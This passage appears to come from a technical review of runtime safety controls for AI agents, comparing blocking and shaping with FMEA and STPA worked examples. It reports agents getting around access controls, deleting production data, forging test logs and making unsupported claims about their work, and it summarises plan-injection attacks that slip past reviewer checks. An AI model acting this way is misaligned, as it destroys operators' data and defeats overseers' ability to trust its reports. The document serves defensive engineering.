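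Auto mode reduces this problem by sending people fewer requests, but Anthropic still recommends that users check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Hospitals face a similar problem with prescribing software, and some have used hard-stop alerts that doctors can't click past.

### A car that waited before braking

Designers can also reduce false alarms by making the system wait before it responds. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and described what the software did in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

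| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discarded the record of her movement |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause before any hard braking |
| 0.2 seconds | The pause ended, and the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |

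Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the pause, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the human operator could take over, but she got no alert to do so. By the end of the pause, the hardest braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash, and it was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact it couldn't avoid. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

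Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. By a rough calculation, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph under the software's limits on how abruptly it could brake, or to about 23 mph with the more abrupt braking that Uber later allowed.

The pause in Uber's software delayed the brakes, which were the safety response, so the car kept moving towards the woman at about 19 metres per second. When a safety layer delays a server restart, it delays the risky action itself, and the servers keep running while someone checks the command.

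The NTSB accepted that a brief pause can be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. But it found that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. It named the operator's distraction by a video streaming on her phone as the probable cause. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the car's factory emergency braking to prevent radar interference, so the design depended heavily on the operator.

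The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop watching a system that seems to work without them. Complacency can develop when a system rarely needs intervention, so reducing false alarms may worsen it while easing the approval fatigue that comes from too many requests.

After the crash, Uber removed the pause and let the software brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms. This is limited evidence that the pause had been unnecessary, because the new tests ran at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before, and Uber had also improved how the software tracked and predicted pedestrians' movements. In the company's simulation of the crash, the newer software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

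## Experiments and trials that compare the two

Few experiments compare blocking and shaping on the same agent. TRACE compared a well-timed slowdown with badly timed slowdowns and with no slowdown, but not with a gate that stops the robot. AGENT-RISK compared only gates that block actions, and Liu and colleagues' insulin controller combined a soft adjustment with a hard filter. Three studies do compare blocking with something close to shaping, in learning robots, in a simulation of many agents and in insulin pumps. Two others compare blocking with no enforcement.

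### The nearest safe action or a different one

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to keep a learning agent within a set of actions that an algorithm has verified as safe. Suppose a drone's controller proposes a thrust of 9 when only values from 2 to 6 are safe. (The numbers are invented.)

| Method | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|
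| Masking | The agent can only choose a value from 2 to 6 in the first place | Blocking |
| Replacement | The layer discards the 9 and uses another safe value, such as 3.1 picked at random, or a prepared failsafe action | Blocking |
| Projection | The layer changes the 9 to 6, the nearest safe value | Shaping |

The barrier filter that slows a robot near an obstacle works by projection, while shields use masking or replacement.

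The researchers tested the three methods on two simulated tasks: balancing an upside-down pendulum and keeping a drone hovering despite random disturbances. They trained agents with five versions of standard learning algorithms and ran each with ten random seeds. All three used the same set of safe states, so the differences in results came from how each method changed actions, not from which states were considered safe.

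No agent protected by replacement, projection or masking ever broke the safety rule. Unprotected agents broke it during training, even after their performance had levelled off. Since the three methods were equally safe, the comparison is about how well the agents did their job. In the drone task, averaged over the learning algorithms, replacement with a random safe action earned more reward than projection or masking, and it intervened less often than projection.

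Projection picks the closest safe action, which puts the drone right at the edge of what is safe. The researchers noticed that this often leaves few safe actions for the next step, and after several unsafe proposals in a row, the drone has hardly any room left. A random safe action usually falls further inside the limits, which helps explain why it beats the closest one. Projection also requires the layer to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Small numerical errors sometimes left that problem with no solution, so the layer needed a backup. Krasowski and colleagues don't recommend projection unless a designer already has a barrier function or a similar tool.

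Projection did poorly partly because its agents, like agents trained behind a shield, could come to rely on the corrections. When the researchers subtracted a constant penalty from the reward each time the layer stepped in, agents with either replacement or projection needed fewer interventions and earned more than the average unprotected agent. Projection gained the most from this change.

Other studies that Krasowski and colleagues review have mixed results for blocking. In one on driving, an agent with masking learned slightly faster than one with projection. In another, an agent with masking reached its goal less often than one with projection, perhaps because the masked agent had only three actions to choose from.

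This is older work on two simple tasks, and the researchers call for harder tests before anyone draws broad conclusions. Two features of the tasks also favour replacement. First, a drone chooses again almost immediately, so one random action barely sets it back, whereas an operations agent that ran a random harmless command instead of restarting a server would get nothing done. Second, the tasks involve agents that can learn from a penalty, which a language-model agent that has finished training can't do. The finding that carries over best is that the smallest correction now can leave an agent in a worse position later.

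### When the repair doesn't work

*Controlled Agentic AI Systems* (Miller, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also compared refusal with projection. Several simulated agents, with ships as the main motivating example, had to avoid collisions, keep their distance from each other and stay out of forbidden zones. One version of the safety layer replaced any forbidden action with a conservative fallback, such as stopping. A second version "repaired" the action by looking for the closest permitted one. Miller ran the simulation 30 times with each version and 30 times without a safety layer.

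| Safety layer | Steps that broke a rule | Average change to the agents' actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Repair by projection | 83.2% | 12.7 |
| Refusal with a fallback | 3.3% | 10.4 |

Refusal looks far better here, but the projection used for repair did not work properly. A working projection returns only permitted actions, yet this one left the agents breaking a rule in five steps out of six. Miller suggests three likely causes: limits of the software that searched for the closest action, permitted actions that fall into separate groups, and rules that involve several agents at once. For example, a ship can pass a rock on the left or the right but not in between, and a search that makes small adjustments may get stuck in the middle. If two ships each correct their own course on the assumption that the other won't turn, they can still end up too close.

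So the experiment compared a faulty method of repairing actions with a working method of refusing them. The result is still useful to a designer, because a fallback such as stopping is easier to implement correctly than a search for the best permitted action. Krasowski and colleagues also had numerical problems with projection on much simpler tasks, although their version never broke the safety rule.

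The repaired actions also differed from the agents' proposals by about 23% more on average than the fallback actions did, even though a projection should make the smallest possible change at each step. Miller's explanation is that small changes at each step don't add up to a small change over a whole run, which fits the example of the drone that keeps getting pushed back to the edge of its safe set.

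The 3.3% average failure rate for refusal is misleading, because the reported average and spread are only possible if the layer failed at every step of one run and never failed in the other 29. The agents in that run may have started in a position from which even the fallback broke a rule, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. One failed run in 30 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%.

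The agents also broke a rule at every step when left alone, so false alarms were impossible in the test. Miller's results don't compare how much useful work the agents did either, and a fleet that stopped would score very well on avoiding violations. In a separate test with agents trained together, projection left no violations in a fixed set of situations and changed the actions by only 0.03 on average. Repair may work well when the proposed actions are already nearly acceptable, which is probably closer to how a competent agent behaves. There are no figures for refusal in those situations.

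One clear failure in a simulation like this is enough to show that a repair method fails. But the simulation can't be used to estimate how often refusal or repair would fail in a real system, because that depends on the agents' proposals and the rules, and Miller chose both. Miller suggests combining the two methods, with a fallback for cases the layer can't repair.

### A warning that ends the run

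Many software agents have a language model review their plan before they carry it out. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, found that this review was only advisory in all five agent frameworks tested, including AutoGen and LangChain. If the reviewer raised a warning, the software recorded it and continued. Wang then changed only one thing, making any warning end the run.

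The tasks were everyday jobs such as handling email, files and calendars. In each attacked run, an attacker added a harmful step to the agent's plan, and two language models judged whether the final plan achieved the attacker's goal. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Warnings recorded | Warnings end the run |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed set that includes open-weight models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
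| Five commercial models on 50 tasks, lowest to highest | 26.4% to 58.0% | 0% to 2.0% |
| The same five models on 200 tasks | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo, three of these models | 56.2% | 15.4% |

Many of the attacks that still succeeded got through because the software couldn't interpret the reviewer's warning. On AgentDojo, 47.3% of attacks on Grok-4 succeeded for this reason, compared with 2.5% for each of the other two models. So designers who want to enforce warnings need a fixed format for them, or a rule for unclear ones. In a separate test with unclear warnings, a simple set of rules let 15.0% of attacks through, while a small model trained for the purpose let through 0.71%. But for one type of unclear warning, the trained model also halted every harmless task.

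Wang sums up the argument in a formula. If p_d is the chance that the reviewer detects an attack and p_e is the chance that the software acts on the warning, then

chance that an attack succeeds ≥ 1 − p_d × p_e.

If the software never acts on warnings, p_e is zero and a better reviewer makes no difference. The experiment's results don't fit the formula well, though. With a measured p_d of about 0.71, at least 29% of attacks should succeed even when every warning ends the run, but only 10.8% did. When warnings are merely recorded, almost all attacks should succeed, but only 48.3% did. Wang attributes this second gap to agents that sometimes stop by themselves, but they would have had to stop after almost three-quarters of the warnings to account for it. Some attacks probably failed for other reasons, and the formula counts every attack that the layer doesn't stop as a success. Even so, a warning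 can't stop an attack if nothing acts on it.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Wang counted every halted run as a failed attack, so a layer that halted everything would have a perfect score. Such a layer would also have a high false-alarm rate, but the measured rate was 1.6% for the five commercial models on 50 harmless tasks each, or four halts in 250 runs. Halting a run also leaves the user's own task unfinished. If an attacker targeted one task in 1,000, the mixed-set results suggest that ending runs would prevent about 0.375 successful attacks per 1,000 tasks and halt about 16 harmless tasks. Interrupting about 43 harmless tasks to prevent one attack is worthwhile if the attack would leak a company's passwords, but not if it would only send a silly email.

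The attacker in these tests was also unusually powerful, because it could write directly into the agent's plan and put the harmful step back each time the agent revised it. An agent that took the advice and removed the step would find it there again, so the test understated how well advice normally works. When the harmful instruction arrived in a tool's output instead, two of 110 attacks succeeded with warnings recorded and one of 111 when warnings ended the run, too few successes for a useful comparison. A persistent attacker could still beat the enforced version. When the attacker had eight attempts at wording each attack, 56% to 60% of attacks got past the check that had done best in an earlier test.

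Wang compared blocking against having no enforcement, so the study doesn't show that blocking works better than shaping. None of the tests slowed the agent down after a warning or removed only the harmful step. One test included a form of retry gate, which discarded a suspicious plan and let the agent write a new one up to three times. The retry gate let 5.3% of attacks through, compared with 1.1% for a check that ended the run if the plan differed too much from a clean one. Wang split 338 runs among four such defences, so the difference is only a few attacks.

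### Insulin pumps that stop and insulin pumps that adjust

Automated insulin pumps offer the closest test of the two approaches on people. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood sugar from rising too high, but too much insulin can push it dangerously low. A pump can use readings from a sensor under the skin to predict blood sugar. *Control-IQ Technology Positively Impacts Patient Reported Outcome Measures and Glycemic Control* describes a pump that can run either of two programs. Basal-IQ suspends insulin when it predicts low blood sugar, while Control-IQ raises or lowers the dose when it predicts high or low blood sugar.

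Suspension is a block that resembles a circuit breaker, because the pump later resumes delivery by itself. Its fallback is unusually mild because a short pause in insulin does little harm, although a long one lets blood sugar rise.

*Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Beck and Raghinaru, 2020) reports a 13-week randomised trial with 109 people aged 14 to 72 who had already used the adjusting program for six months. The researchers assigned 54 of them to keep it and 55 to switch to suspension only. Everyone used the same type of pump and sensor. The table gives averages for the 13 weeks.

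| Share of time with blood sugar | Adjusting | Suspension only |
|---|---|---|
| In range (70 to 180 mg/dL) | 67.6% | 60.4% |
| Above 180 | 31% | 38% |
| Below 70 | 1.75% | 1.84% |
| Below 54 | 0.29% | 0.31% |

After accounting for initial differences between the groups, the adjusting program increased time in range by 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 8.3), or about 85 minutes a day. The gain from working software may be larger, because a software issue forced the researchers to suspend the adjusting program for about four of the 13 weeks, affecting 50 of its 54 users. Excluding that period raises the estimated gain to 7.5 points.

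Blocking did as well as adjusting against the danger that both programs guard against. Time below 70 was about 25 minutes a day with adjustment and 26 with suspension. The confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 3 minutes a day less with adjustment to about 6 minutes more, so a large difference in either direction is unlikely.

Nearly all of the benefit of adjustment came from less time with blood sugar above 180 mg/dL, which complicates the comparison. A program that only shaped risky doses would make them smaller, but Control-IQ can also give extra insulin, which a program limited to suspension can't do. The people who kept Control-IQ may have done better because their pumps could treat high blood sugar, not because reducing a dose is better than suspending it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group whose pumps could reduce the dose gradually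 but never raise it.

Other studies found similar results. In a comparison of 136 adults, *Hybrid Close-Loop Systems Versus Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend and Sensor-Augmented Pump Therapy* reports that 52.4% of those with an adjusting pump spent more than 70% of their time in range, compared with 32.7% of those whose pump only suspended insulin and about a fifth of those whose pump did neither. Both automated groups spent less time with low blood sugar than the third group. The study did not assign pumps at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A randomised trial of another manufacturer's pump also found better control with adjustment than with suspension, according to Skyscape's *Improved Glycemic Outcomes With Medtronic MiniMed Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Delivery* (2021). When the researchers set a lower blood-sugar target for the adjusting pump, its users spent more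 time in range without more lows.

*New closed-loop insulin systems* describes the earlier six-month trial that compared Control-IQ with an ordinary pump and sensor. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. Time below 70 fell from 3.6% to 1.6% with Control-IQ and from 2.9% to 2.3% without it, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. The people in the 2020 trial came from the Control-IQ group, so those who switched to suspension kept most of that reduction in lows but lost most of their extra time in range.

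The benefit for low blood sugar may be less consistent than the benefit for time in range. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found that time in range was 11.75 percentage points higher than with standard treatment, but found no clear reduction in daytime low blood sugar.

In the trial by Brown and colleagues, nobody in either group had a blood-sugar low severe enough to need someone else's help. With 55 people in the suspension group, that result is compatible with a true risk of up to about 5% over the 13 weeks, so the trial was too small to show which program better prevents rare emergencies. Its other limits are that the participants attended specialist university clinics and already knew the adjusting program well, and that the pump's manufacturer supplied the adjusting systems.

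A pump also has advantages that most agents lack. It controls one quantity, its sensor reports the result within minutes, and eating sugar or giving more insulin can often offset a wrong dose. The operations agent has similar advantages when it restarts servers in batches, but not when it sends an email or deletes a backup.

### Blocking a doctor

The final comparison tested a safety layer on people rather than on an autonomous agent. In 2010, Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of a hard-stop alert in prescribing software. The alert blocked orders for a dangerous combination of drugs and made doctors less likely to go ahead with it, but the trial ended early because the alert had delayed treatment that some patients needed.

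The delays count toward f, the harm that follows a refusal, in the threshold (c + f)/L. For most patients, the doctor could presumably choose another drug, so f was small. For a patient who needed the blocked drug soon, f could be larger than the harm from the combination. A single rule for everyone treats these patients the same, so it can block a drug for a patient who would be better off taking it, even when the warning about the combination is correct.

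Doctors differ from software agents in ways that limit the comparison. A doctor may know something about the patient that isn't available to the software, which makes overriding the doctor's judgment more harmful. An agent often has no such private knowledge, and its reasons for a command may be what the safety layer should guard against. But a doctor who can't place an order can phone a colleague, while an unattended agent may have nobody to ask.

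The trial also complicates the lesson from Anthropic's test, in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A hard stop prevents people from clicking past warnings, but it also blocks the few who read the warning and had a good reason to continue. Letting them through quickly requires an exception, and if that exception is easy to use, others may start clicking through it too.

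### The five comparisons

| Study | What it compared | What it found | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues | Masking, replacement and projection for learning agents in two simulated tasks | All were safe, and replacement earned the most reward on average | Whether this holds for complex tasks or for agents that have finished training |
| Miller | Refusal with a fallback, repair by projection, and no layer, in 30 simulated runs each | Rules broken in 3.3%, 83.2% and 100% of steps | How a repair method that works would compare, or how much useful work each layer allows |
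| Wang | Warnings that end the run and warnings that the software only records | Successful attacks fell from 48.3% to 10.8% in the mixed set | Whether blocking is better than shaping, or how often it would interrupt real work |
| Brown and colleagues | Insulin pumps that adjust the dose and pumps that only suspend it, in 109 people | 5.9 more points of time in range with adjustment, and about the same time low | Whether the gain came from gentler reductions or from the ability to raise the dose |
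| Strom and colleagues | Ordering software with and without a hard-stop drug alert | Fewer dangerous combinations, but delayed treatment for some patients | How an agent would respond to the same kind of block |

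## Using failure-mode analysis to choose a control

The right control for a particular command depends on what the command could break, so the five comparisons can't settle the choice. Engineers in older industries make such choices one failure at a time, using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways a system can fail in a table and rate them to show which most need a control. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, dates the method to 1949 and traces it to a US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

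### From a function to a control

An FMEA of the operations agent would have six steps:

1. List what the agent is supposed to do, such as deleting old backups.
2. List the failure modes of each function, which are the ways it can go wrong. The agent might delete the live database instead.
3. Work out the effects and causes of each failure mode. Here customers lose their records, perhaps because the agent mistook the production servers for test servers.
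4. Rate the severity of the effect, the occurrence of the cause and the difficulty of detection, each from 1 to 10. A 10 means a danger to life, a cause that happens very often, or a failure that current checks would almost certainly miss.
5. Rank the failure modes and assign controls, starting at the top.
6. Rate them again with the controls in place.

The first five steps follow the generic procedure in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025). The sixth is useful because different controls change different ratings. A block lowers the occurrence rating, restarting ten servers at a time instead of 400 lowers the severity rating, and an alarm for failed restarts lowers the detection rating. A control changes these ratings only once someone has built it. AIAG, a North American car-industry group, specifies in a correction sheet (2020) that the risk stays the same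 if the team takes no action.

### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

Engineers traditionally ranked failure modes by multiplying the three ratings, which gives a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000. Suppose the operations agent has these two failure modes:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the only copy of a customer database | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
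| Gives a log file the wrong name | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 |

The products are equal, though only the deletion is catastrophic. The ratings are positions on a scale, not amounts, so their product doesn't measure risk. Suppose the deletion's severity of 10 stands for a loss of 10,000 minutes and its occurrence of 2 for a 0.1% chance, while the log file's severity of 2 stands for a loss of 10 minutes and its occurrence of 5 for a 1% chance. The expected loss is then 10 minutes for the deletion and 0.1 minutes for the log file, a hundredfold difference.

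The detection rating is also a problem for agents, because detecting an irreversible action helps only if it happens before the action takes effect. In a factory, an inspector who catches a faulty part before it ships prevents the harm. At PocketOS, the founder noticed the deleted database quickly, but too late to stop the deletion. A good detection rating would have lowered the product of the ratings without making the data any safer.

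In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings with tables (VDA QMC, *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, 2023). The tables give each combination of ratings an Action Priority of High, Medium or Low, with severity counting most, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou compares a failure rated 10, 6 and 2 on these scales with one rated 2, 6 and 10. Both products are 120, but the dangerous failure gets a High and the trivial one a Low.

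For a High, the team must either improve the controls or justify in writing why the existing ones are enough. For a Medium, it should do one or the other, and for a Low, it needn't do anything. In a simulation of 10,000 combinations of ratings, Barsalou found that acting on every High and Medium required about as many actions as acting on every failure whose ratings multiply to 100 or more. The tables therefore seem to affect which failures get attention more than how many, although simulated ratings may not resemble real ones.

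The tables can still rate a severe failure Low, since a severity of 8 with an occurrence of 1 is Low whatever the detection rating. That may be reasonable for a car part with a long record, but a team would struggle to justify an occurrence of 1 for a new agent. In older practice, according to Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual* (2020), any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever the product of its three ratings. A team could keep that rule alongside the newer tables.

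### Six ways the operations agent could fail

The ratings in this example are illustrative.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes production data | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |
| Repeats a failing command in a loop | 4 | 7 | 3 | 84 |
| Sends private data to outsiders | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| Overspends on cloud services | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 |
| Acts on stale data | 7 | 6 | 5 | 210 |
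| Drifts slowly from its task | 6 | 5 | 9 | 270 |

Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection ratings gives slow drift a higher priority than deleting production data. The Action Priority tables rate both the deletion and the messages to outsiders High, as they do any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, an occurrence of 2 or 3 and a detection rating of 7 or more.

Neither ranking determines which control to use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that links each failure mode to its causes, the signals that reveal it, and the controls that limit it. To choose between blocking and shaping, a team also needs to know whether anyone can undo the harm, how the harm grows with repetition, how soon someone would notice it, and what the agent can safely do instead.

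| Failure mode | Can anyone undo it? | Growth with repetition | Time to detection | Fallback action | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes production data | Not if the backups go too | One command can do all the harm | Minutes, but too late | Keep the data and call an engineer | Block |
| Repeats a failing command | Usually | Grows with each retry | Seconds | Stop retrying and report the error | Throttle, then circuit breaker |
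| Sends private data to outsiders | No | The first message does most of the harm | Days, or never | Save the message as a draft | Approval |
| Overspends | Partly, by cancelling the service | Grows with time and price | Up to a month | Keep existing services and buy nothing new | Throttle on spending |
| Acts on stale data | Often | Grows with each wrong action | Minutes to hours | Leave the servers as they are | Delay until the layer has rechecked the data |
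| Drifts from its task | Mostly, if caught early | Slow at first, then faster | Hours to days | Save the work and hand over to a person | Circuit breaker |

One command is enough to delete a database or leak a password, so the layer has to intervene before the command runs. It can block deletions of production data if the agent rarely needs them. Blocking every message to an outsider would stop the agent from answering customers, so a person approves only messages to new recipients. Approval works only if requests are rare enough for people to read them. If the agent writes to 50 known customers and one new customer each day, the reviewer sees one request instead of 51. The layer can still block any message that contains a password.

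The throttle slows a retry loop, but the loop continues until the breaker stops it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to other software. An agent that retries every two seconds would make that many calls in about five and a half hours. If the throttle starts with a two-second wait and doubles it after each failure, the agent can retry only ten times in the first hour, which gives an overloaded service time to recover.

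For overspending, the throttle has to limit money rather than commands, for example by counting each new service's full monthly price against a budget.

Waiting can reveal an error when an agent is using stale data. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that relied on an eight-day-old notes file instead of checking the current code. It wrongly concluded that a login feature was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild the feature. Checking the current code before making the change would probably have caught the mistake.

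For slow drift, a breaker could count commands that affect systems outside the assigned task and stop the agent after, say, three in any 20 commands.

### What incident reports can fill in

Al Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 bug reports to find their 547 confirmed failures. Their categories roughly match the six failure modes.

| Failure mode | Nearest category in the study | Reports |
|---|---|---|
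| Deletes production data | Destructive operations | 134 |
| Repeats a failing command | Execution looping | 2 |
| Sends private data to outsiders | Secrets leakage | 44 |
| Overspends | Resource overprovisioning | 2 |
| Acts on stale data | Contextual forgetting | 89 |
| Drifts from its task | Constraint and instruction violations | 221 |

One report can belong to several categories, and some matches are loose. For instance, an agent can violate an instruction on its first command without any drift.

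Reports like these are most useful for finding failure modes that a team hasn't thought of. In 100 of the reports, an agent got around access controls or permission limits, so the table also needs a row for ways around each block. The study also counted 86 reports of an agent making unsupported claims about its own work and 53 of an agent forging evidence, such as a fake test log. A team therefore can't give a failure a good detection rating just because the agent is supposed to report it.

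The reports also help in judging severity. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 failures (about 60%) as high or critical, and the share was about two thirds for failures during bug fixing or configuration.

These reports can't supply the occurrence rating, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. If the 134 destructive operations came from 100,000 tasks, the rate would be 0.13%. If they came from 100 million, it would be about 0.0001%. People are also more likely to report severe and visible failures. The two reports of looping are poor evidence that loops are rare, because the researchers left out six agent frameworks whose bug reports mostly concerned tools and usage, where loops may tend to appear. The counts also depend on how reports are labelled. Only two are labelled overprovisioning, but 48 involved a financial loss.

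Even good failure counts go out of date. Reports of contextual forgetting fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026, perhaps because newer models can process more text at once.

### Hazards when every part works

FMEA starts from a part or function that fails, so it can miss accidents in which nothing fails. Slides published by IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, give the example of a European Mars lander that hit the ground at 300 km/h although all its components operated as designed.

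The operations agent could cause a similar accident. Suppose two copies of it look after the same 400 servers, and the service needs 300 of them. Each copy has a gate that checks whether a restart would leave enough. With 310 servers healthy, each copy proposes restarting a different ten at the same moment. Both gates work as designed, but neither accounts for the other's approval, so each counts 310 and approves, which leaves 290.

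System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for hazards of this kind by treating safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give practical guidance on using it. It has four steps, according to Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back.
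3. Identify commands that would be unsafe in some situation.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a hypothetical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They preferred it to FMEA because FMEA is less suited to risks that arise from interactions. They also concluded that a valid control can fail because it comes too late.

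A safety layer also gives commands, so a team can apply the same analysis to it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four kinds of unsafe control action, which the table adapts to blocks and limits.

| Unsafe control action | In the operations agent's safety layer | In another system |
|---|---|---|
| No block when one is needed | The gate allows a deletion because a production server has "test" in its name | Knight Capital had no automatic halt |
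| A block that causes harm | The gate stops a database migration halfway | A hard-stop drug alert delayed treatment |
| A block too early or too late | The monitor flags a command after it has run | Uber's software paused for a second before braking |
| A limit lifted too soon or kept too long | The breaker closes after 15 minutes, but the faulty update is still there | Cruise's robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged a pedestrian |

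A stricter gate makes missing blocks less likely but harmful blocks more likely, so the team has to check each change against all four rows.

In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) analyses Amazon's warehouse robots this way. In one scenario, 50 robots share a system designed for 20, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 m/s would then travel about 30 centimetres further before it began to brake, even though no part has failed. The resulting requirement is that, in at least 95% of cases, the robot issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person within braking distance.

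In another scenario, a robot stops for a person, then starts moving again once its vision software's confidence recovers, while the person is still 0.8 metres away. A circuit breaker that lets an agent act again whenever the risk score falls could fail in the same way, so it should also check that the person has left.

Negri's original design could only run normally or make an emergency stop. The proposed design adds intermediate responses, such as lower speeds. But shaping can fail in the same four ways as blocking. In one scenario, the robot slows near a person, but only to 1.5 m/s when the limit is 1.0 m/s. The design is still in development, and Negri describes planned trials but reports no trial results.

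STPA also covers the people who set the limits. Carlucci and colleagues used a related method to examine what AI companies publish about their safety procedures. They found a named role that could expand an AI system's deployment, but none that could cut it back. Such a role may exist without appearing in public documents. For the operations agent, the team should name someone who can tighten each limit as well as someone who can lift it.

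### Are the ratings only guesses?

A fair objection is that nobody has enough experience with new agents to rate their failures. For example, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the method to an AI system that deceives the people training it. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low, but gives no measurements to support these ratings. Syed and colleagues describe their severity ratings as illustrative judgments. Asking a language model to fill in the table doesn't solve this, since *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) lists inconsistent ratings among the weaknesses of that approach.

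Small errors can also change the ranking. If each of the three ratings for slow drift is one point too high, correcting them lowers their product from 270 to 160 and moves slow drift from first place to fifth.

The choice of control is less sensitive to the exact ratings. The layer should block deletions of production data whether their occurrence is rated 2 or 5, because the choice depends on facts engineers can check, such as whether a backup survives the deletion. Carlucci and colleagues similarly note that different analysts using STPA would produce different results, but that the method leaves a record of their judgments that others can audit.

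Writing the ratings down also lets a team test them. Suppose the team defines an occurrence rating of 3 as at most one failure in 10,000 commands. Two failures in the first 1,000 commands would be strong evidence against that rating, because the chance of seeing at least that many if it were correct is at most about 0.5%. The team can test a detection rating by planting a failure in a copy of the system and timing how long people or monitors take to notice it.

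*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on an AI system that processes documents for financial audits. The test used four severity levels, each tied to a response. Catastrophic findings halt automated processing, critical ones go to a person before anyone relies on the result, marginal ones get periodic checks, and the software handles negligible ones alone. In 220 runs on synthetic documents, fixed rules sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking.

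The researchers also planted errors in some of the documents. Their monitors couldn't distinguish those documents from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. A team that had rated such errors as easy to detect would have learned that its rating was wrong. The test doesn't establish that the severity levels match real losses, since no real audit was at stake.

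Occurrence is the hardest rating to confirm for the worst failures, because supporting a rate of at most one failure in 10,000 commands would take about 30,000 commands without a failure. For deletions of production data, running that test on the live system without a block would put the database at risk. The team therefore has to decide whether to block deletions based on how severe and irreversible the harm would be, before it knows how often the agent would attempt them.
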